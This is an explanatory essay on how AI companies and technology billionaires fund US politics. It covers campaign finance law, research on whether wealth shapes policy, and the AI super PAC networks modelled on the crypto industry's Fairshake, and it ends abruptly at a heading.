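# Technology billionaires, AI money and the political backlash against them

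## Background: campaign money rules, technology fortunes and AI regulation

Technology billionaires and artificial intelligence (AI) companies are among the biggest spenders in American politics. They pay for election advertising, lobby the officials who regulate them and sell to the government. They sometimes take government jobs, and they own some of the main places where Americans argue about politics. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, AI developers and a small group of executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups aligned with the industry, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money. Some donors want light national regulation of AI, while the AI company Anthropic has paid for campaigning in favour of stronger safeguards. Critics object to both kinds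 of spending because they think so much money from so few people distorts democracy.

Before 2010, federal law would have kept much of this money out of elections in its present form. Companies could not use their own funds for ads urging people to vote for or against a candidate, and an individual could give a political committee no more than $5,000 a year. Three court decisions, one from 1976 and two from 2010, led to the change.

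### Buckley, Citizens United and SpeechNow

The Federal Election Campaign Act, which Congress passed in 1971 and amended in 1974, capped a person's donations to a candidate at $1,000 per election. It also capped anyone's independent spending, meaning spending not arranged with the candidate, at $1,000 a year per candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the cap on donations but struck down the cap on independent spending.

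*Buckley v. Valeo*, a summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers the Act, sets out the Court's reasoning. Almost every way of reaching a mass audience takes money, so a ceiling on spending is in practice a ceiling on speech, and only a weighty public interest could justify one. The Court accepted preventing corruption, and the appearance of it, as such an interest. A large gift to a candidate can be part of a *quid pro quo*, in which the donor gets an official favour in return. Someone who buys advertisements without consulting the candidate is much less likely to have struck such a bargain. The Court rejected the government's argument that spending caps were justified because they would even out the resources of rival candidates. It said that independent spending did not "presently appear" to carry the dangers of large gifts, which left open the possibility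 that later evidence would show otherwise.

Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer its film attacking Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds to pay for advertisements urging a vote for or against a candidate, or for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four (SCOTUSblog, *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*).

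The official summary reproduced in Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC* gives the majority's two arguments. The first is that political speech does not lose its protection because the speaker is a corporation. If Congress could silence corporations for being rich, it could also silence newspapers, since most of them are corporations with money too. The second is that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". The Court reasoned that donors may well gain influence over officials, or access to them, but that neither counts as corruption in the legal sense.

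Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought this definition far too narrow. He predicted that interest groups would get their way by threatening politicians with hostile advertising. This is a good objection, because a group whose threat works doesn't have to buy the ads and so has no spending to report.

Two months after *Citizens United*, the D.C. Circuit extended its reasoning to donors in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). SpeechNow, a small association, planned only to run advertisements for and against candidates. One supporter, Fred Young, wanted to give it $110,000, which was 22 times the annual limit. The FEC argued that candidates would be grateful to such groups and would give their donors special access. The judges replied that *Citizens United* had already rejected that argument. They reasoned that if independent advertisements cannot corrupt, neither can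 gifts to a group that buys only those advertisements, so the government had no interest to weigh against the donor's rights. They struck down the limit on gifts to such groups but upheld the duty to register and name donors, because voters have an interest in knowing who pays for speech about candidates.

The system therefore rests on one claim about how politicians behave. In 1976 the Supreme Court treated that claim as a provisional judgement about the facts. Since 2010 it has been a rule of law, which lower courts cannot set aside whatever evidence a litigant presents.

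Even before 2010, *Buckley* already let any rich individual buy unlimited advertising alone. That year, *SpeechNow* let them pool their money with others' and hand it to professionals, and *Citizens United* let companies do the same with corporate funds.

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court loosened the rules further in *NRSC v. FEC*, striking down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports the Court's view that the government may target only *quid pro quo* corruption. The limits on what a donor may give a party still stand, as the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* points out, so the ruling by itself does not let a billionaire give a party unlimited money.

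### Candidate committees, super PACs and dark money groups

After these rulings, donors can give to three main kinds of group. A candidate's committee runs the campaign. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. A dark money group is a nonprofit that spends on politics without having to name its donors. Many of these are "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code.

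| | Candidate's committee | Super PAC | Dark money group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that one person may give | $3,500 per election (2025–26) | No limit | No limit |
| Money from companies | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Donors' names | Public above $200 | Public above $200, though a donor may be another group | Mostly secret |
| Contact with the candidate | The candidate controls it | No coordination on advertising | No coordination on independent advertising |

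One supporter can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election and a national party committee up to $44,300 a year (Stoetzer, 2025, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*). Primary and general elections count separately, so the limit for a candidate is $7,000 over a campaign.

Super PACs spend their money on independent expenditures, which support or oppose a candidate without coordination with any campaign. By law, the spender may not act in concert with the candidate or at the candidate's "request or suggestion". However, the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* describes a 2011 FEC opinion that lets candidates personally ask for gifts to a super PAC, up to $5,000 from an individual. Candidates may also be able to attend events where other people ask for unlimited amounts.

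Under the rules in the FEC's *Other filers*, a dark money group that spends more than $250 on independent expenditures in a given election must report them. But a donor who gives for the group's general purposes, without earmarking the money for election advertising, can stay anonymous. The group can also pass the money to a super PAC, which then lists the group as its donor rather than the original donor.

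Independent expenditures in the 2024 elections totalled $4.43 billion, according to the FEC (2025). Super PACs spent $2.72 billion of this, and hybrid PACs, which keep a separate bank account for unlimited gifts, spent another $1.37 billion. Organisations that were not political committees reported only $86 million under their own names. Yet according to Petry (2026), in *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden*, nonprofits and shell companies with secret donors spent $1.9 billion or more on federal races, nearly double the 2020 record. Most of that $1.9 billion must therefore have gone through other committees or into advertising outside the reporting rules.

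The FEC is supposed to enforce these rules. It publishes campaign finance reports, writes regulations, answers legal questions in advisory opinions and brings civil cases against violators. According to the LobbyComply Blog, it has six seats, no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, and every official decision requires four votes. Partisan deadlock is common even when all the seats are filled, and the commission lost its quorum at the end of April 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on 7 December 2026 that two commissioners remained, with a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two nominees whose confirmation would restore the quorum.

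The law stayed in force throughout, and Garrett (2025) notes that the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes. But the courts had allowed unlimited giving to super PACs on the premise that these groups act independently of candidates. The agency responsible for checking that independence could not open a civil case at any point during the 2026 general election campaign.

### The size of the fortunes and the billionaires' share

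The AI boom has made a few companies so valuable that political spending is cheap for their owners. In September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center put OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and described the chipmaker Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. A one per cent stake in a trillion-dollar company is worth about $10 billion on paper. A $10 million political donation is a thousandth of that, the same proportion as $200 for a household with $200,000 in savings.

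Political Wire's *Billionaires Are Swaying Elections Everywhere* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis which found that 300 billionaires and their immediate families gave more than $3 billion in the 2024 federal elections, 19 per cent of all contributions. Five presidential elections ago, before *Citizens United*, their share was 0.3 per cent. The average billionaire donor family gave roughly $10 million in 2024, which Common Dreams, drawing on the same analysis, compares to the combined giving of 100,000 typical donors.

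The court rulings are probably not the only cause of this sixtyfold rise in share. The largest fortunes also grew enormously over the same years, and the Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics* cites the technology and market booms and lower taxes as well as the courts. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. The 19 per cent also covers billionaires from every industry, so it does not measure technology money alone.

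By 1 March 2026, the 50 billionaire families who gave the most had put more than $433 million into the midterms, nearly 80 per cent of it in support of Republicans. *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) reports these figures from Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group. The total covers only the first part of the election cycle and cannot be compared with the 2024 share.

### What AI companies and their critics want from government

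Much of the argument is about which level of government should write the rules. Several states have moved ahead of Congress. New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Many companies and investors would prefer federal pre-emption, a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter. They argue that a developer cannot sensibly build one product to fifty sets of rules, and that differing state laws would slow American companies in a race with China. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, argues for a single national approach on similar grounds. Companies also want quick permits for data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and enough electricity to supply them. Developers have a financial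 interest in clear limits on liability lawsuits, which decide who pays when an AI system causes harm.

Critics of pre-emption want states to stay free to regulate AI, at least until Congress passes something as strong. Congress could set a minimum standard and let states go further, replace state laws with one strict national standard, or cancel them and put nothing in their place. The last option most alarms safety advocates. Anthropic, which sides with them, gave $20 million to a nonprofit in the rival Public First network. The nonprofit opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", which is a narrower position than opposing all pre-emption. Opponents of data centres have more local complaints about electricity bills, the environment and the quality of life nearby, and some want a temporary ban on new building. Those who favour broad liability argue that companies will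 take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause. As of July 2026, bills in Congress had stalled, despite wide agreement in both parties that some federal rules were necessary.

### Dislike of AI, distrust of its leaders and objection to their power

Public hostility to the industry includes several attitudes that people can hold separately. One person may dislike AI itself, because of what it could do to jobs or because of a nearby data centre. Another may use a chatbot every day but distrust the people who run the company that makes it. A third may object to neither the product nor the executives, but only to anyone having so much political influence.

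Polls often measure one of these but are cited as evidence of another. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their own area. Their main reasons were the environment and quality of life, so the poll is evidence of attitudes to local building but only weak evidence of attitudes to campaign donations. PBS's *How the new class of billionaires solidified outsized political influence* cites a *Washington Post*/Ipsos poll in which 58 per cent said billionaires' campaign spending is bad for the country. Those respondents were judging political power, but that of billionaires in general rather than AI executives.

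The difference affects what would satisfy people. A moratorium stops a data centre but leaves its owner free to fund any super PAC, while a cap on donations would not help a resident worried about the electricity bill. Someone who objects to concentrated political power has the same reason to object to Anthropic's $20 million as to an equal donation from an investor in OpenAI, regardless of whose AI policy is better.

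## Does concentrated wealth distort democracy? The arguments and the measurements

The complaint that a few rich people have too much political power is a chain of claims, and someone can accept the early ones while rejecting the later ones.

1. A small number of people own far more than everyone else.
2. Money buys the means of influence, such as advertising, lobbyists and media companies, so these people have far more of those too.
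3. They therefore have more say than other citizens over what the government does.
4. As a result, policy ends up further from what most citizens want.

Hardly anyone disputes that wealth is unequal, and billionaires' 19 per cent share of federal contributions in 2024 is good evidence that wealthier people have more means of political influence. People disagree about whether those means actually produce influence, and about what exactly would be wrong if they did.

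### Rawls and political equality

The philosopher John Rawls gave the argument its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and *Political Liberalism* (1993). He distinguished a liberty from its worth to the person who holds it. A cleaner and a billionaire have the same legal right to publish their opinions, but the billionaire can do much more with it. Rawls accepted that gap for most liberties, provided that economic inequalities benefited the worst off. He made an exception for the political liberties, which include voting, standing for office and political speech. He held that these must have their "fair value", meaning that people with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of winning office and influencing decisions, whatever their income.

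Rawls made the exception because politics is a competition for limited space. Only one candidate can win a seat, and voters and legislators have only so much attention, so more influence for one person means less for another. A neighbour's better holiday, by contrast, doesn't make yours worse. Rawls accepted some unequal influence, since an unusually persuasive or hard-working citizen may fairly have more. But he objected to wealth determining who has more, and he criticised *Buckley* for ruling out spending limits as a way to prevent that.

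Joshua Cohen, in *Money, Politics, Political Equality* (2001), turned the idea into a principle of equal opportunity for political influence. Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) defends democracy on the grounds that it wrongs people to be placed below others in a social hierarchy. On this view, if a billionaire's wishes count for more than yours in making rules you must obey, you have a complaint even when the billionaire wants the same rules as you.

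An objection based on outcomes needs all four claims and fails if policy matches what citizens want, while an objection based on equality needs only the claims that establish unequal say. If a donor spends $20 million to obtain AI safeguards that most voters already favour, the money is harmless on the outcome view but still objectionable on the equality view.

The equality view has its own difficulty, because many things besides money give people unequal influence. A newspaper columnist or a popular actor has more influence than a typical voter, and few people want to cap it. Egalitarians can answer that a columnist's influence depends on the continuing consent of readers, who are free to leave, while a super PAC donor only has to write a cheque. That answer is incomplete, because advertisements also have to persuade somebody and some people inherit newspapers. Egalitarians need a theory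 of which sources of influence are fair, which a general objection to inequality does not supply.

The Campaign Legal Center applied the outcome argument to the AI industry in September 2026. It argued that super PAC money can determine who is able to run a viable campaign, who wins a close race and how the winner votes on bills the donors care about. When an industry's biggest companies dominate the discussion of their own regulation, it said, ordinary people's views are "drowned out" and the companies tend to get the policies they paid for. It counted Anthropic among the big spenders, along with OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and concluded that the United States has in effect become a plutocracy, a country ruled by its rich.

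The $180 million in the Center's count measures the means of influence, not how much influence the money bought. The phrase "drowned out" also implies, as Rawls assumed, that attention is roughly fixed. Yet heavy spending can make people notice an issue they would otherwise have ignored, and some of them will then organise against the spender.

### Whether technology wealth is a special case

The Campaign Legal Center itself points out that oil and pharmaceutical companies have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. It describes the AI donors as copying a method the cryptocurrency industry had already tried. Molly White, who tracks political spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries, likewise calls the AI donors the newest entrants in an existing system. This raises the question of why technology should be singled out.

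One answer is that technology fortunes bring kinds of power that oil fortunes lack. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) gives the example of Elon Musk, who controls the dominant satellite internet company, a large carmaker and a global platform for his own opinions. An oil executive who wants to reach the public usually has to buy space from someone else.

Another argument is that governments depend on these companies. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, draws on the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, who points out that many large technology companies supply governments with security and surveillance systems. Trade secrecy and investigative privilege shield those systems from public view. A company can also move its business across borders, while the agencies that might enforce the law against it are small and divided by jurisdiction.

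Governments also know less than the companies do about the technology they are trying to regulate. According to Chesterman, the underlying research began in publicly funded universities, but industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. Legislators may have to ask developers what their models can do.

None of this makes a technology billionaire's donation more effective than an oil billionaire's of the same size. If technology wealth is special, it is because its owners also have other ways to influence politics, which a limit on campaign money would not remove.

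### Speech, rival donors and the power of voters

Defenders of unlimited spending say that a cap silences the speaker and deprives voters of information. The Supreme Court has largely agreed since 1976. Rawls responded by comparing spending limits to the rules of order in a debate, which restrict how long each person talks so that everyone can be heard, without restricting what anyone says. I think the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a debate has a neutral chair, whereas campaign finance law is written by sitting politicians, who gain from any rule that makes it harder for an unknown challenger to become known.

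A different defence is that rich donors cancel each other out. AI politics is an example, since Leading the Future and Public First back different policies. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June that AI super PACs had already spent $43.3 million on congressional races. But rival donors can offset each other only where they disagree. A voter who wants a data centre moratorium gains little from a contest between a network that wants light national rules and one that wants stronger AI safeguards, unless one of them takes up the voter's cause. On the equality view, the problem remains even if two sets of billionaires do offset each other, because other people cannot afford to compete with them.

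The simplest defence is that donors do not cast the votes. The statistician Andrew Gelman, discussing research on inequality and policy in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), noted that rich supporters could not buy the New York mayoralty for Andrew Cuomo. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* reported in October 2026 that AI super PACs were changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties' voters. Critics reply that much of the influence comes before anyone votes. Move to Amend, a group that campaigns against corporate political spending, argues in *The New Political Kingmakers* that candidates soften their positions to attract an industry's support or to avoid becoming its next target. This repeats Justice Stevens's point about threats, and it means that lost elections do not prove that the money had no effect.

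These are mostly claims about what happens in practice, and political scientists have tried to test several of them.

### Does policy follow the preferences of the rich?

The most famous study is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens and a team of researchers had collected questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed change in federal policy. For each of 1,779 proposals, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with a median income and among people with a higher income than 90% of Americans. They also recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

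Gilens and Page then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how closely each group's support is associated with a policy's adoption, holding the other groups' positions constant. Bashir (2015) reprints the results. A larger coefficient means adoption rises more steeply with that group's support.

| | Group considered alone | All groups considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
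| Economic elites (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's analysis, policy seems to follow the preferences of average citizens until the calculation also includes those of richer people and organised interests. The coefficient for average citizens then falls almost to zero, while the other two barely change. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens get what they want mainly when one of the other groups happens to want it too. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their finding.

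The result depends on separating the influence of two income groups that want nearly the same things. Across the 1,779 proposals, support among people at the middle of the income distribution and support among those at the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Gilens and Page attributed some of this to shared survey error and lowered the figure to 0.78.

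Bashir used simulated data to argue that the method could return a coefficient near zero for average citizens even if they had more than half as much influence as the elites. He reported this result in over 20 per cent of trials. I would not put much weight on the simulation, because it discarded about 95 per cent of the datasets, and the ones it kept had unusually weak links between average citizens' preferences and policy. Rerunning it with all the datasets, and without reducing the outcome to yes or no, cuts the misleading results to under 1 per cent.

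Bashir's simpler count is harder to dismiss. In the whole dataset, a majority of middle-income people and a majority of the affluent took opposite sides only 185 times, and the middle-income group got its way in 47 per cent of those cases. Bashir also points out that the Gilens and Page model explains less than a tenth of the variation in which proposals succeed. The government adopted 23 per cent of the changes that neither income group favoured.

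In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same 185 disagreements more closely. The rich won 98 and the middle won 87, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Over the 22 years, the rich averaged one extra win every two years.

However, this count overstates the middle's influence. Most proposed changes fail whoever supports them, and middle-income people were more often the ones defending the status quo. In 67 of their 87 wins, a proposal they opposed did not pass. When Branham and colleagues looked at adoption rates, they found that the government enacted 37 per cent of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26 per cent of those that only the middle favoured. This is a real advantage, though far from the total dominance that the newspapers described. It also did not always help conservatives. The rich got 15 conservative changes that the middle opposed,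 but also 8 liberal ones. One policy that the rich favoured and the middle opposed was wider access to abortion through the drug RU-486.

In 2015 Peter Enns made the broader objection that people in the middle usually get about the same policies as they would if politicians listened only to them, because their preferences resemble those of the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this was not an adequate account of representation, and that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this difference applied to only 5.1 per cent of the data, and that closing the gap would have changed about 20 policy outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

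The two were partly arguing about different things. If only outcomes matter, 20 policies out of more than 1,800 is not many, although it depends on which 20. Someone who cares about equality would still object to people getting their way because somebody more influential agreed with them.

### Enns's 2026 reanalysis

In May 2026 Enns went further in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, arguing that one of Gilens's main methods was unsound. To separate the rich from the poor, Gilens had also limited one analysis to proposals on which support at the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed by more than 10 points. The coefficient was 0.46 for the rich and 0.02 for the poor. Enns argued that this restriction creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each of two groups disappears when the groups are combined.

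In an invented example, the rich like two proposals more than the poor do. These proposals have 20 and 40 per cent support among the poor, and their chances of adoption are 40 and 50 per cent. The poor like two other proposals more than the rich do. These have 60 and 80 per cent support among the poor, and their chances of adoption are 35 and 45 per cent. Within each pair, the proposal with 20 points more support from the poor has a chance of adoption 10 points higher. But a straight line fitted through all four proposals is exactly flat, so an analyst who pooled them would conclude that the poor have no influence. This happens because the proposals the rich prefer start with better odds and, by construction, have less support from the poor.

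Enns found this pattern in the real data. When he added a variable marking which proposals the rich preferred more than the poor did, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich. He also simulated a world in which both groups had equal influence. When he applied Gilens's method to that world, he still got coefficients of roughly zero for the poor and 0.49 for the rich.

These data cannot show which group politicians listen to, and Enns does not claim that rich and poor have equal influence. In another simulation, policy followed only the rich, but his corrected method still found that the poor had influence because the two groups' preferences move together so closely. He argues that the data still show that policy responds to the public as a whole. On a common scale, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such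 as unions.

In an exchange on his blog, Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since proposals that the rich prefer do have a better chance of becoming law. That is roughly what people mean when they say the rich have more influence. Enns replied that better odds for a proposal hardly help the affluent when most of them oppose it. His article gives the example of a plan to cut $700 million from Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Only 17 per cent of the affluent supported the plan, but because even fewer of the poor did, 6 per cent, it counts as one of the proposals that the rich prefer and that have better odds.

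I think both have a point. The better odds are real, but people at the 90th percentile probably don't cause them. In Enns's account, organised interests, politicians or the extremely rich may have wanted such proposals, while nearly everyone else, including the merely well-off, did not.

Evidence from other sources is mixed too. Enns reports that Brunner, Ross and Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that people with less income got less representation. But *No, capitalist liberal democracies – like the US – are not oligarchies*, a blog review written to rebut the oligarchy claim, accepts that a gap in responsiveness exists, while noting that some studies found otherwise.

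The data in this dispute use people at the 90th income percentile to represent the affluent, which limits their relevance to billionaires. A family at that level earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California might make together. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires accounted for much of the influence they detected, but their data cannot test this. The data also stop in 2002, eight years before super PACs existed.

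Surveys cover only proposals that are already under discussion. One reader of Gelman's post suggested that no policy reaches the agenda unless some faction of the very rich supports it. That is a guess, and hard to test, but if it is right, studies of this kind understate the power of wealth because they leave out policies that no such faction supports.

### What the very rich want

If billionaires wanted the same policies as everyone else, their extra influence would have little effect on outcomes. Few researchers have managed to ask them about their policy views. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area for *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013) and found them well to the right of the public on taxes, regulation and social programmes. The sample was small and local, and most of the people in it were millionaires,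 not billionaires.

Technology founders differ from this picture in a way that matters for AI. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019) and compared them with campaign donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs supported redistribution about as strongly as Democrats did, including higher taxes on people like themselves. They were liberal on social issues and favoured free trade and immigration. But they were much closer to Republicans on regulation, especially of labour markets.

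So whether more power for technology founders would widen inequality depends on the issue. It might bring both more generous social programmes and weaker rules for companies. The survey suggests that founders generally lean towards the light AI regulation that Leading the Future wants. But the survey predates the AI boom, and at least one AI company, Anthropic, has funded the other side.

For *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), Page, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe searched for everything the 100 richest Americans had said in public about several policies over about ten years, and compared it with their political giving. Most had said nothing about taxes, and nearly all had said nothing about Social Security, the public pension system. Yet many gave money to politicians and groups that wanted to cut both. Page and his co-authors called this "stealth politics" and argued that it prevents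 voters from holding billionaires to account for unstated positions.

The biggest AI donors fit this description badly. The Campaign Legal Center calls their spending an "open effort" to elect candidates who will advance their policies. When spending is open, opponents at least know whom to argue with, and this may partly explain why these donors have attracted so much opposition.

### What donors get from politicians

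Joshua Kalla and Broockman tested whether money buys access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. The members due to attend had all donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which offices received an email describing the visitors as local campaign donors and which received one describing them only as local constituents.

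Among offices that expected donors, 12.5 per cent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that expected constituents. Including other senior staff, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. Because the emails were assigned to offices at random, differences in the visitors' wealth or connections cannot explain the gap.

This is the best evidence that giving money gets a person more of a politician's time, but it comes from one experiment with one group and one bill. Each percentage is based on a small number of meetings, and the experiment did not measure whether anybody changed a vote afterward. The majority in *Citizens United* expected donors to gain access and did not count that access as corruption, so the finding makes no difference to the law. It matters a good deal on the equality view, because a legislator's time is the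 kind of limited space that Rawls had in mind.

Attempts to trace money through to votes in Congress have found less. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder began by asking why political spending was so small if donations bought policy. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 federal elections, when the government's annual budget was nearly $2 trillion. Defence companies and their staff gave roughly $10 million while competing for more than $130 billion in contracts. If donations that small bought policy, the returns would be enormous, and companies should have kept giving more until the returns fell.

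Ansolabehere and his co-authors reviewed about 40 studies of donations and congressional votes. In three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. The reviewers concluded that most giving is a form of political participation, more like supporting a charity than investing. In their view, donors give because they care about politics, and legislators vote according to their party, their beliefs and their constituents.

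The argument relied on most of the money coming from large numbers of individuals in modest amounts. That was a fair description of 2000, when billionaires supplied a fraction of one per cent, but it is a poor one of the 2026 election cycle, in which a company can give $20 million at once. Studies of roll-call votes also miss bills that never reach a vote and changes to the fine print, where a donor might get help more easily.

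Threats could also explain the puzzle. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan formally modeled the kind of threat that Justice Stevens had predicted. In their model, the donations that researchers can see account for only a small part of a group's influence. The theory explains the puzzle well but is hard to test, because it predicts small visible spending whether or not money has power.

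### What campaigning does to votes

A threat to spend money against a politician is frightening only if the money can change votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) examined this by combining 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends letters or canvassers to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later use a survey to compare their choices with those of voters it did not contact.

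"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" gives zero as its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people choose in a general election. Contact made long before polling day could shift opinions, but the shift faded before people voted. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and they sought out the voters who would mind. Campaigning did change votes in primaries and ballot measures. Primary voters can't rely on party loyalty, as most people can in a general election, because all the candidates belong to the same party.

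Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, while super PACs buy a lot of television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, covers elections from 2000 to 2018. Part of its analysis compares votes in neighbouring counties that belong to different television markets. These counties may have similar voters but receive different stations, so voters in one may see many more of a candidate's advertisements than voters in the other. The comparison helps separate the effect of advertising from the tendency of campaigns to advertise where they are already doing well.

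Research has found that an advertising advantage wins votes, mainly by persuading people rather than by getting supporters to turn out. The effect was small in presidential elections and several times larger in down-ballot races such as state attorney general or treasurer. That fits the experiments reasonably well, since advertising has the most effect where voters know the least about the candidates.

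In these results, the effect of advertising on the vote depends on how much more one side advertises than the other. Two rival donors who each pay for 1,000 advertisements may leave the result about where it was. This is good evidence that rival donors cancel out each other's effect on votes. However, the winner may still feel grateful to one donor and nervous about the other.

### How many votes a campaign moves in a primary and a general election

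In an imaginary congressional district, 60,000 people vote in a party's primary and 350,000 vote in the general election. A super PAC has $1 million to spend on one of the two elections. Suppose first that its advertising persuades 2 per cent of voters to switch from candidate A to candidate B. This figure is illustrative and does not come from any of the studies.

In the primary, 1,200 people switch. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the gap between them changes by 2,400 votes, or 4 percentage points. In the general election, 7,000 people switch and the gap changes by 14,000 votes, which is also 4 points. If the same percentage of voters switch, the gap changes by the same number of points, so low turnout does not by itself make advertising more powerful.

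The primary is the better buy because $1 million is likely to persuade a larger percentage of voters there than in the general election. It comes to nearly $17 for each primary voter but less than $3 for each general election voter. Most general election voters also stay loyal to their party, so each dollar probably persuades fewer of them. Suppose the effect in the general election is a tenth as large, or 0.2 per cent.

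| | Primary | General election, same effect | General election, smaller effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 60,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Spending per voter | $16.67 | $2.86 | $2.86 |
| Share who switch | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Voters who switch | 1,200 | 7,000 | 700 |
| Change in the gap | 2,400 votes (4 points) | 14,000 votes (4 points) | 1,400 votes (0.4 points) |

If candidate A would otherwise have won by 3 points, the $1 million reverses the result of the primary but not of the general election.

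The spending advantage depends on reaching primary voters without paying to reach everyone else. A super PAC can do this with letters, phone calls and some online advertising, because states keep records of who has voted in past primaries. This is much harder with broadcast television, because most people who see a primary advertisement will not vote in the primary. Each extra supporter who turns out also adds a larger share of the vote in a small election. An additional 1,200 votes for B is 2 per cent of the original primary vote and about a third of one per cent of the general election vote.

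Many congressional districts are safe seats, which one party is almost certain to win in the general election. In such a district, $1 million spent on the general election would probably achieve nothing. If it switched 1,200 people's votes, they would be about a third of one per cent of those who vote in November. The same sum spent in the dominant party's primary could decide who goes to Congress.

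## How the AI industry's super PAC networks are built and funded

The AI super PACs copied the design of Fairshake, a network that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. Nearly all of Fairshake's money came from two cryptocurrency companies, Coinbase and Ripple, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Reuters' *The New Kingmakers* (2026). Fairshake raised a very large sum, supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few opponents to make other politicians notice.

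Fairshake's main target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised the cryptocurrency industry. It spent $40 million supporting his opponent, Bernie Moreno. White, in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, points out that the advertisements were about manufacturing jobs and immigration, not cryptocurrency. Brown lost and Fairshake took the credit, though he might have lost anyway, since Ohio voted for Donald Trump by 11 points on the same day. Even so, the result could deter other politicians if they believed Fairshake had caused it. When Brown ran again in 2026, strategists told Reuters that he had gone quiet about cryptocurrency. He won, despite $64 million of industry spending on the race.

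Fairshake also spread smaller sums across races that its candidates were almost sure to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyal politicians and produces an impressive win rate. After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races they were favoured to win but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

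### Leading the Future

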